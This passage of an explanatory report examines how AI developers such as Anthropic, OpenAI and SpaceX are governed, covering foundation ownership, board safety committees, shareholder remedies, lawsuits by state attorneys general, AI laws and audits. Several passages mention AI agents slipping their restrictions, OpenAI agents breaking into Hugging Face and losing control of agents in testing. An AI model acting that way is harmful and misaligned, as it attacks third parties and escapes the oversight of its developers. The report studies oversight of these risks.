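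Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays until the company had taken certain precautions, but would not say whether it had ever halted a release. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is an obvious case to ask about, because it would be good evidence that the committee works if the committee demanded the delay. If executives made the decision themselves, there is still little public evidence of whether the committee works.

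OpenAI could also try to change the terms. A researcher quoted by Fortune said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if its structure makes it hard to go public at a good valuation. The attorneys general would have to agree, so the safety committee's authority depends partly on their willingness to refuse.

### Companies that foundations own

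Denmark has much longer experience of companies controlled by nonprofit foundations, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Studies have found that these companies are about as profitable as ordinary ones, even though foundation board members cannot pocket the profits and so might be expected to supervise weakly.

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), by law professor Henry Hansmann and economist Steen Thomsen, compared 113 Danish foundation-owned companies using data from 2003 to 2008. The companies did better financially when the foundation's board was more distant from their managers, for example because fewer people served in both the foundation and the company. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance lets a foundation's directors judge a business by its results, as an owner would, instead of defending it as its managers might. The comparison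 can't rule out that better-run companies were more likely to choose this structure in the first place.

The Carlsberg Foundation is unusual in that an outside body chooses its directors. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects all five from among its own members, so the brewer's executives have no formal part in choosing the people who control the company. Neither Anthropic's Trust nor the OpenAI Foundation has a comparable outside body.

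The Novo Nordisk Foundation has shown that a nonprofit controller can act quickly. It holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77% of the votes. By October 2025 the share price had fallen by more than half from its peak the year before, and the company had already replaced its chief executive. The foundation then demanded a bigger change to the board than the company's chair, Helge Lund, would accept. Lund and six other directors announced they would leave. Within a month, shareholders elected a new board chaired by Lars Rebien Sørensen, who also chairs the foundation.

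The foundation had enough votes to win and a candidate ready, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. But Sørensen had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive for 16 years, so he was close to the company. The foundation also acted because the business was doing badly. A foundation that replaces the board after a fall in the share price might not do so to stop a profitable product. The Danish research also measures financial results, so it can't show whether a foundation would do that either.

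The OpenAI Foundation has a large economic stake, as the Danish foundations do, but little distance from the managers. Anthropic's trustees are more distant because they elect other people as directors, but their Trust receives no dividends and has no simple measure of how well it is doing. A public supervisor must approve changes to the Danish foundations' charters, while Anthropic's Trust, according to loops, does not have to make any public filings about its trust agreement.

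In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often than other companies did. This may reflect patience with good managers or reluctance to dismiss bad ones. Either way, a reviewer shouldn't assume that a controller with no profit motive will be quick to remove a chief executive.

### One week before a release

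Suppose a new model is due out next Friday, and a board's safety committee doubts it is safe. The tests were rushed, and in some of them the model worked around its restrictions. Executives say they can fix the problem after launch. The table shows what happens next and marks what the public documents leave unclear. For SpaceX, it assumes the board has created a safety committee.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX |
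|---|---|---|---|
| Who must tell the committee? | **Unclear:** the Trust gets notice of some actions, but perhaps not of a product release | **Unclear:** the committee can review safety work, but may have no deadline for receiving results | **Unclear:** the charter's rules on control do not cover this |
| Who decides first? | Executives | Altman or someone he designates | **Unclear:** Musk or xAI's managers |
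| Who can say no? | A majority of the board; **unclear** whether the committee can do so alone | The safety committee | A majority of the board |
| Who can overrule the refusal? | The Trust, by replacing directors | **Unclear:** perhaps the Foundation's full board | Musk, by replacing directors |

At Anthropic, the committee's best option is to ask for a full board meeting. If all four Trust directors want a delay, they win by four votes to three, and the founders can't remove them. If one of the four sides with management, the release goes ahead. The trustees could replace that director, but they would have to learn of the dispute, agree and find a candidate before Friday. The founders and employees might try to override the Trust, but if that takes more than a week, the delay should last at least until they finish.

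Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have helped with the first step. If the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided to proceed after a full assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities, they had to share that decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust before acting on it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so a reviewer should check whether the current version keeps this duty and how many days' notice it requires.

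If its members agree, OpenAI's committee can halt a release without persuading the commercial board, even if Altman has approved the release and the model has passed every threshold. Altman's allies might then ask the Foundation's full board, on which he sits, to reverse the halt or change the committee's membership. Boards can usually do either, but the memorandum may limit this power, and an attempt to weaken the committee would probably draw the attention of the attorneys general. Under the safest rule, the halt would stand until the full board had explained its reversal in writing.

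At SpaceX, the committee may not learn of the release. xAI is a separate subsidiary, and its managers could launch a model without a vote by SpaceX's directors. If the directors found out, they could vote to delay the release, since the clause that protects Musk's job doesn't remove the board's authority over the business. But Musk could use a written consent to replace the directors his shares elect that same afternoon. On a board of eight, that would be five directors, enough to reverse the vote.

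A director who loses such a vote can still resign and explain why. If a director of a listed US company resigns over a disagreement about how it runs its business, the company must, within four business days, report the resignation, describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. If the director resigned on Monday, the public might see the letter before Friday's launch. This would not stop the release, but it would give customers and regulators a specific warning from someone who had seen the evidence.

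### What each choice costs

The easiest improvement is to require the board to vote yes before the company releases its most capable models. The release is then delayed if a seat is empty, directors are tied or the test results arrive late. However, a few stubborn or absent directors can also hold up a safe and useful model. If the model helps hospitals catch infections, the delay harms patients too. The company can limit this problem by applying the rule only to models above a stated level of capability and by giving the board a fixed period to decide, such as ten working days.

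A larger majority of independent directors also helps. In the invented example, a fifth Trust seat raised the chance of a delay from 49% to 76%. But the founders would lose one of their three seats, and the board would lose some technical knowledge. The founders know the models far better than most outsiders, who may stop the wrong models. Giving the independent directors their own expert staff would help, though it costs money and the staff may come to depend on the company's engineers.

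Dividing control between founders and trustees can cause deadlock over larger decisions. If Anthropic's board and founders disagree about changing the charter, the old terms stay in force, even if everyone agrees those terms are flawed and disagrees only about how to fix them. The founders' rule for settling disagreements among themselves doesn't resolve disputes with the Trust. Mediation would be slow, and letting either side break the deadlock would give that side control.

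Trustees with no stake in the company's success cannot profit from a reckless release, but they also lose no money when they block a good one or stop paying attention. In the formula from the section on incentives, their *a* is zero, as Altman's is, so their decisions depend on what else they care about. A trustee who expects blame for a disaster but none for a missed cure will refuse too often. A trustee who enjoys the position may refuse too rarely, especially if colleagues decide every year whether to renew the appointment. A single term of several years would make trustees more independent but also make a bad trustee harder to replace.

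Paying trustees in company shares would bring back the conflict of interest that the Trust exists to avoid. It would be better for the trustees or the safety committee to publish a statement after each disputed release, explaining what they knew, who wanted to go ahead and why they agreed or refused, but leaving out details that would help an attacker. A few years of these statements would show whether they ever refuse a release and whether their refusals were justified.

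Some way of overriding trustees is still necessary, because they can be wrong for years. Anyone seeking an override should have to publish their reasons and then wait, perhaps six months, before it takes effect. The delay would prevent a group that had lost patience over one release from using the override in time to affect it, while still letting shareholders remove trustees who had lost almost everyone's confidence. However, a badly run Trust could seriously damage the company during those six months.

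## What shareholders can still enforce

An investor who can't outvote a company's founders or trustees can still sue, propose a resolution or refuse to buy the shares. Since March 2025, Delaware and Texas have made it harder to sue, and Texas and the SEC have made it harder to propose resolutions. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies and SpaceX is a Texas one, so their shareholders now have very different rights.

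### Suits over deals with the controller

Almost any shareholder could once bring a derivative suit. According to Mint, a holder of nine Tesla shares won a case cancelling Musk's 2018 pay package, although an appeal restored it in late 2025. Such a suit usually costs the shareholder little, because the lawyers take their fees from whatever they recover. Any damages go to the company.

Judges mostly leave business decisions to the board, but they are more suspicious of a deal between a company and its controller, who is on both sides. Delaware courts traditionally made the controller prove that the price and the negotiations were fair. This test, called entire fairness, depends on so many facts that judges rarely dismissed a case early, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). Even a fair deal could therefore be expensive to defend.

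A controller could avoid the test by getting approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the unconnected shareholders. The court set this rule for buyouts in 2014 and extended it to other controller deals in 2024.

In March 2025 Delaware passed Senate Bill 21, which protects most deals between a company and its controller from shareholder lawsuits if either a board committee or the disinterested shareholders approve them. A controller who takes the company private still needs both approvals for that protection. The committee needs only two directors, and the board decides whether they are disinterested. If a director of a listed company counts as independent under stock-exchange rules, a court must presume that the director is disinterested unless a shareholder shows otherwise.

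Six weeks later, Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, sued over an asset the company had bought from its majority owner. A committee had approved a price of $107 million, but the deal closed at $117 million, and the outside shareholders never voted on it. Under the 2024 rule, a court would have examined whether the price was fair, but the new law could allow the committee's approval to end the case.

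Rutledge argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken power away from Delaware's Court of Chancery. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, holding that the Court of Chancery still hears these suits and that the legislature may change the rules it applies, even for most deals made before the law passed. The justices did not decide whether Clearway had overpaid or whether the law was a good idea.

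Bebchuk and Kastiel think it was a bad one. On the Council of Institutional Investors' podcast, Kastiel said that a controller now needs approval only from two independent directors the controller has selected for the purpose. He gave the example of a controller who buys an asset worth 40% of the company on very favourable terms. If the company is worth $100 billion and sells that $40 billion asset for $30 billion, a controller with 13% of the stock loses $1.3 billion as a shareholder and gains $10 billion as the buyer.

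The two professors also expect controllers to issue non-voting shares and sell them without losing votes, as Meta's new share plan would let Zuckerberg do. They reviewed every sunset clause at public dual-class companies and found that most can be amended without outside shareholders' support. An investor should therefore check whether the charter gives outside shareholders a separate vote on removing the clause.

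The law's defenders say companies needed clearer rules. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* praises the "certainty" and "clear roadmap" the law gives dealmakers, and Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) calls its protections for directors "common-sense". Both firms advise companies on this kind of deal. Law professors filed briefs on both sides of the case.

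The new law's defenders are right that the old test made fair deals expensive to defend. But a committee's approval is a good substitute for a court's review only if the committee would refuse a bad deal. That is doubtful at Meta, where Zuckerberg's votes elect every director. It is more plausible at Anthropic, where the Trust could choose directors who don't depend on the founders for their seats. The law is too new for anyone to know how often committees refuse deals, but a reviewer could start by counting the ones they reject or renegotiate.

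A shareholder has even less chance against a foolish decision that doesn't enrich the controller. In *Delaware's Dual Class Dilemma*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Craig Ferrere of Harvard Law School describes how the payments company Block bought the music service TIDAL. Jack Dorsey and a co-founder control Block, though together they own less than 11% of it. Dorsey proposed the purchase while spending the summer with Jay-Z, a musician associated with TIDAL. A committee of directors learned that TIDAL was failing and under criminal investigation, but still approved the purchase for $306 million. The court thought the decision seemed terrible but protected the directors because most were independent and had acted in good faith.

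Ferrere wants directors to show that they acted for a proper purpose whenever someone with a small stake can remove them, but courts have generally not required this. A board that approves a reckless AI release in good faith, with no personal interest in it, has the same protection as Block's board.

### The price of suing SpaceX

Texas lets a listed company bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a chosen percentage of its stock, up to 3%. SpaceX chose 3%. At the offering price of $135, confirmed in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), the company was worth about $1.77 trillion, so the calculation is

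0.03 × $1,770 billion = $53 billion.

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* gives a figure of roughly $37 billion because it uses an earlier valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Shareholders can combine their stakes, but they would need about 393 million shares, roughly 60% of all the shares sold in the offering. The three pension systems whose leaders complained to Musk in May 2026 have a little over $1 trillion between them, so they would have to put about 5% of everything they own into SpaceX to reach that number. Some large early investors might come closer, but those with business ties to Musk may not want to sue him.

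A federal court has enforced a similar threshold at another Texas company, though SpaceX warns that further challenges are possible. Texas law still requires shareholders who reach 3% to prove fraud or one of the other specified kinds of serious misconduct. SpaceX can also ask a court early on to rule that the directors reviewing a deal are independent. If the court does so, shareholders need new facts to challenge the directors' independence.

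### Arbitration and the ban on class actions

When a company misleads investors and its share price later falls, the investors usually sue together in a class action. Any money recovered goes to them, not to the company. Natalia Renta, who opposes mandatory arbitration, writes in *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses* (Chief Investment Officer) that such suits have recovered about $100 billion in 30 years.

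For decades the SEC discouraged companies from going public if they required shareholders to take their claims to private arbitration. It dropped this policy in September 2025. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New Shareholder Arbitration Policy* (2026), the SEC concluded that federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and that its own job was to make sure companies disclosed them. It took no position on whether any particular clause is enforceable. Delaware then banned its companies from requiring arbitration of disputes over their internal affairs, but the ban doesn't cover SpaceX, which is a Texas company.

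Fortune (2026) describes SpaceX's rules as sending all shareholder claims to arbitration. The prospectus describes a longer route:

1. Shareholders must sue in the Texas Business Court.
2. If another court makes a final ruling that it won't send the case there, the dispute goes to arbitration.
3. If a court rules out arbitration too, the case goes to the federal court in Houston, or to local state courts if the federal court has no jurisdiction.

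The rules ban class actions at every step and also rule out juries. Consumer Finance Monitor suggests that the class-action ban could matter more than the arbitration clause. Suppose a false statement by SpaceX costs investors $13.50 a share. An investor with 100 shares loses $1,350, which is too little to pay for a lawsuit. Together, the owners of all the shares sold in the offering lose about $8.6 billion, which would easily pay for one. SpaceX itself warns that a shareholder's costs could exceed what they recover.

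Courts may not enforce all of these restrictions on shareholder lawsuits. Federal law gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over some important securities claims and stops investors from waiving a company's basic obligations under that law. SpaceX believes its shareholders can still agree to use a Texas court but admits that this is untested. There is also little case law on class-action bans that apply outside arbitration.

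Renta counted more than 330 listings in the year after the SEC changed its policy and found a mandatory arbitration clause only at SpaceX. Some of the other companies may have feared putting off investors, but many were probably Delaware companies, which have less freedom to adopt such a clause.

### Directors who ignore a danger

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to monitor the company for serious problems. The duty to monitor comes from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge said directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Later decisions allowed suits against directors who never set up a system, or who had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. The shareholder must show bad faith, and most of these cases fail.

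Marchand v. Barnhill, decided in 2019, is the best-known exception. In 2015, listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the company's board had no food-safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. It called food safety "mission critical" and said that complying with ordinary food regulations did not show that the board itself was overseeing food safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge used similar reasoning to allow a suit against Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX.

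Safety is as central to an AI developer's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. If a developer's directors had no regular way to learn about dangerous test results, a shareholder would have a strong case. But Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety committees, so a shareholder would probably have to show that directors knowingly ignored a warning.

Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came to light in July 2026. If either board does nothing and its models break into another company, those earlier incidents may make it easier for a shareholder to show that the board ignored a clear warning.

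The case is weaker if the release breaks no law. Breaking into computers is illegal, but releasing a model that makes weapon design slightly easier may not be. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. In 2009, one dismissed most of a suit that accused Citigroup's directors of ignoring the danger of subprime mortgages. Directors who read the test results, argue about them and release the model anyway have also done much of what the duty requires, even if their decision is terrible.

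Senate Bill 21 made it harder for shareholders to get evidence of what directors knew. Before suing, shareholders can still usually inspect board minutes and papers, which would help them show that a board never discussed safety. But they now have much less access to emails, which might show that directors privately understood a danger barely mentioned in the minutes. At SpaceX, shareholders would also have to satisfy the 3% rule and Texas's stricter standard of misconduct.

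The shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue to enforce its directors' duty to balance profit against other interests. Anthropic's shareholders need $2 million of stock to sue, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price, so a small foundation could afford a large enough stake. OpenAI isn't listed, so its shareholders would need 2% of the company, which would be $20 billion of stock if the company were worth $1 trillion.

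Such a suit would still be hard to win. Directors meet their duty to balance interests if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that a sensible person might approve. If they had no conflict of interest, a failure to balance normally doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith, so a charter can protect them from paying damages. A court could order the board to reconsider, but that would help the public only if the order came before the release. Shareholders who wanted more profit could use the same law to challenge a safety delay.

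### Who may propose a resolution

Since 1942 a federal rule, Rule 14a-8, has let shareholders put proposals in the voting materials that a company sends to its investors at its own expense. Someone who has held $2,000 of the company's stock for three years can use the rule. Most votes on these proposals are advisory, but they can show a board how many investors want, for example, a report on child safety.

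The SEC has been withdrawing from this system in stages. Its staff used to tell companies whether they could safely leave a proposal out. According to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026), the SEC stopped giving substantive answers in November 2025. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026) reports that it stopped responding at all in August 2026. In September, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 14a-8 and leave the matter to state law and companies' own documents.

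The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that Rule 14a-8 exceeds the agency's legal authority and has kept the states from developing their own rules. A&O Shearman points out that if the SEC lacks the authority now, it presumably lacked it for some or all of the past eight decades. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) predicts that the commissioners, all Republican appointees, will approve the repeal, though lawsuits may follow. The public had until 20 November 2026 to comment.

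The SEC's further argument, that most proposals fail to win a majority, is weak at a company where one person holds most of the votes. Morningstar found that between 79% and 92% of independent shareholders supported recent proposals to end unequal voting rights at Alphabet and Meta. At Meta, 79% support among independent shareholders would appear as about 31% in the published result.

Without the SEC's shareholder proposal rule, shareholders might have to send out their own materials at their own expense. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026) describes a plan that would also let a company leave a proposal off its voting card and still cast votes on it for investors who return the card, unless they tick a box refusing permission.

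Texas already has a stricter rule, under which investors could need as much as $1 million of stock to file a resolution, according to Ballotpedia. SpaceX goes much further. Its prospectus says shareholders must hold 3% of the voting shares, again about $53 billion, for at least six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. The ownership requirement is the main obstacle, because Musk alone has about 85% of the votes and sending him the materials might satisfy the solicitation requirement.

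While the federal rule lasts, a small shareholder could still try to use it at SpaceX. But the rule lets a company exclude proposals that are improper under state law, and SpaceX could argue that its Texas requirements make the shareholder's proposal improper. The SEC's staff would no longer give an opinion. Investors elsewhere may face similar limits. Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports that investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" among states.

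### The pension officials' letter

On 13 May 2026, a month before SpaceX listed, the heads of the New York State, New York City and California public employees' pension systems wrote to Musk. They called the company's planned arrangements the most "management-favorable governance structure" ever brought to US public markets at that scale, CNA reports. They made five main requests and asked for a meeting.

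| Request | SpaceX's terms when it listed |
|---|---|
| One vote per share, or an end to special votes within seven years | Ten votes per Class B share, with no end date |
| A mostly independent board and a separate chair | Exempt from the board rule; Musk is chair and chief executive |
| No protection for Musk against dismissal | Only Class B holders can remove him |
| No mandatory arbitration | Arbitration remains, after the Texas Business Court |
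| Independent approval of deals with Musk's other companies | Musk may compete with SpaceX and do business with it |

The letter changed very little. SpaceX later formed a committee to consider a merger with Tesla, which partly meets the last request, but there is no sign that it did so because of the letter.

Some investors refused to buy SpaceX shares. The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension excluded the company over its "catastrophic governance structure" and a price it considered far too high. Morningstar's analysts thought the valuation was about $1 trillion too high. SpaceX still raised more than $85 billion, though it might have raised more if it had offered shareholders better terms.

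Index investing weakens a boycott. An index fund is committed to holding the shares in its index, so its managers must buy shares in a company that joins, whatever they think of its chief executive. Nasdaq, FTSE Russell and CRSP changed their rules so that very large new companies could enter their indexes sooner, but S&P Dow Jones decided not to change its requirements. The pension systems in New York and California could therefore end up buying SpaceX shares through their index investments even though their leaders had objected to its terms.

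Nasdaq also gives extra weight to companies that have sold only a small part of their stock. SpaceX sold about $86 billion worth, which would count as about $259 billion when tripled. Morningstar notes that this creates demand for a limited number of shares and pushes up the price. Invesco's QQQ Trust, one fund that follows a Nasdaq index, has $470 billion.

Fast entry to an index means that a founder can count on some buyers before offering investors any rights. Requiring a sunset clause for entry would put more pressure on a founder than a letter from three funds that may have to buy anyway. The companies that run the indexes can reasonably argue, though, that an index should reflect what investors can buy, not what someone thinks they should buy.

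### What these remedies do for the public

Most of these remedies protect investors' money. The table compares what they might do for everyone else.

| Remedy | Who can use it | Benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Suit over a controller's deal | Any shareholder in Delaware; 3% at SpaceX | Very little |
| Class action for fraud | Misled investors; SpaceX bans it | Makes it riskier to hide a danger |
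| Suit over failed oversight | Any shareholder in Delaware; 3% at SpaceX | Gives directors a reason to ask about safety |
| Public benefit suit | Holders of $2 million of Anthropic stock | Could make a board reconsider a release |
| Safety resolution | Small shareholders, while the federal rule lasts | May produce a report |
| Refusing to buy | Investors who don't follow an index | Depends on whether buyers care about safety |

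Shareholder fraud suits can help the public. A company that hides a failed safety test may have to pay its investors if the truth comes out and the share price falls. This gives it a reason to publish the result, which customers and regulators can then use.

But a company that honestly warns investors about a model's risks can avoid fraud claims and still release the model. Anthropic has told its investors that AI could be catastrophic for humanity. If a catastrophe happened, they would struggle to argue that the company had misled them about the risk, and the warning would not reduce the harm to people who aren't shareholders.

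## Checks by public authorities, auditors, staff and customers

People who own no shares in an AI company need someone else to restrain it. Officials, auditors, employees and customers can sometimes do this even where one founder holds most of the votes. To judge each group, it helps to ask whether it can see inside the company, compel a change and act before harm is done, and whether it needs the leaders' consent.

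### Attorneys general and the Hershey sale

A charity has no shareholders to sue its managers for misusing its money. US states give that job to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can ask a court to hold the charity to its purpose. This power can also affect a company that the charity controls.

Pennsylvania's attorney general intervened in 2002 after the trustees of the Milton Hershey School Trust decided to sell control of the chocolate maker Hershey. The trust, which funds a boarding school for children from poor families, owned about 30% of the company and held 77% of the votes. More than half of the trust's money was in Hershey stock, and the trustees wanted to spread their investments. When they announced the plan in July, Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30.

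The attorney general, Mike Fisher, said a sale would hurt the local community. On 12 August he asked a court to require court approval for any sale. On 4 September the court barred the trustees from reaching even an "understanding" that could commit them to a sale. An appeal court upheld the order, and the trustees then settled and voted against selling, as Komoroski recounts. According to PLANSPONSOR, a judge also ordered the trust to notify the attorney general in writing if it ever again intended to sell control.

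No Hershey shareholder could have outvoted the trust. Fisher stopped it in 23 days, before it had sold anything and without its consent.

Fisher, who was running for governor at the time, may have been wrong to oppose the sale. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated from share prices that blocking it destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth and cost the trust roughly $850 million. The estimates come from one company's share price and leave out what the town might have lost under a new owner, but they show that an official can win a popular victory at the expense of the charity he is supposed to protect.

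Pellegrini, one of the appeal judges in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, thought Fisher had exceeded his authority. He argued that an attorney general may enforce a charity's terms but may not act as an extra trustee for the public at large. This objection would be weaker in OpenAI's case. The Hershey trust existed for schoolchildren, but the OpenAI Foundation's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so an attorney general who protects the public from OpenAI can claim to be enforcing the charity's own purpose.

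No charity controls SpaceX, and Musk owns his shares himself, so charity law gives officials no say in how he votes them. Anthropic's Trust has no economic stake in the company, so there is little charitable property for officials to protect.

At OpenAI, this power gave California and Delaware leverage to set conditions on the 2025 restructuring. One condition gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign coalition's assessment, calls this the bare minimum, since the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board.

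There is also some evidence that the Foundation's safety committee has used the powers the agreement confirmed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes trial testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no pushback. Kolter would not disclose this in 2025. But outsiders don't know which models were delayed or for how long, so they can't tell whether the delays prevented anything serious.

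### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September 2026 into the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and served a subpoena later that month. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

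The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the lawsuit relies on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community, and on California's law against unfair competition. Neither depends on OpenAI's charitable status, so California could bring a similar case against an ordinary company such as SpaceX or Meta. The state had already opened an investigation in January into sexual images that people made with xAI's Grok, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

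Even with a subpoena, Bonta has struggled to get information from OpenAI. His complaint says the company has admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers as a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

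OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has tested either side's account.

The state also acted late. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". The attack followed in mid-July, and Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. A court order could still prevent another attack, but officials could have prevented this one only if they had heard about the warning in June.

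At least eight other states were suing OpenAI by mid-November over harm they say ChatGPT did to children and other users. A coalition of 15 states has demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In May, ten attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's listing documents carefully. They were worried about Altman's outside investments and about state pension funds that would be "forced buyers" of the stock, Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports.

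Florida's lawsuit, filed in June, is unusual because it names Altman as well as the company. The state's Attorney General wants to hold him personally liable. A fine on the company would cost Altman nothing if he still has no shares in it, but he would have to pay a judgment against him. In the incentive formula, personal liability raises *w*, the weight on harm, regardless of the leader's stake in the company.

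### What AI laws let officials demand or stop

Of the four laws that matter most here, the EU AI Act gives officials the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

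Musk's or Zuckerberg's votes make no difference to any of these powers. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission has to notice the danger before it can act. The Act also has less force over a model that a company is only testing, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let officials stop a release.

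Under the incident rule, a company must report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, it generally has to report only when the model deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A break-in that exposes only passwords and code could fall outside the rule.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety plans and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A new state office will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A reviewer should check whether the final text of Illinois's SB 315 includes a compulsory outside audit and a power to hold back a model, both of which California's law lacks.

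A law that enforces a company's own promises can encourage the company to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU rules. Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and found it weaker. The older policy calls for halting further development when a model reaches critical capabilities, and it covers models used inside the company. The new one drops that commitment and deals mostly with models released to outsiders. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for violating the new framework, so a reviewer should read that one first.

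Fines affect leaders only in proportion to how much of the company they own. The table shows the largest fine that a company with $50 billion of annual revenue could face, and how much of it each leader would bear through their shares.

| Law | Largest fine | Leader with 13% | Leader with 2% | Leader with no shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $195 million | $30 million | $0 |
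| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $130,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

An order to withdraw a model works equally well against all three. Whitehead argues that future AI rules should take these companies' control structures into account. As one way to do this, lawmakers should rely less on fines and more on orders, personal duties and direct reporting to officials when leaders have small stakes.

The state laws may not last. Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. If a later attempt succeeds, the federal government may have little to replace the state laws with except voluntary commitments.

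### Compulsory and voluntary audits

Meta and SpaceX already have to accept some outside audits, which neither Zuckerberg nor Musk can cancel. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and X, must pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor can't have sold the platform certain other services in the previous year. If the audit finds problems, the platform has a month to say what it will do about them. These audits cover the platforms' duties on matters such as illegal content and risks to users, but they don't certify that an AI model is safe to release.

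The audits promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence are voluntary. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for the results.

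National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It also has no technical standards for what an auditor must test. A company could hire a lenient auditor, give it an easy task and still claim to have kept its commitments.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter rules about who may do it. Still, her concern is reasonable, because a public body inspects the firms that audit listed companies' finances and the accord has no equivalent.

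CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by early December the signatories had promised to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for the board committee to meet by then. These are still promises, so when the dates pass, a reviewer should ask who the auditor is, which models it tested, what it found and whether the company can keep the findings secret.

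The committee is likely to be weaker at SpaceX, where Musk can replace its members, than at Anthropic.

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company could see much more than an annual auditor. Dario Amodei proposed these embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and Anthropic committed to letting them in. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

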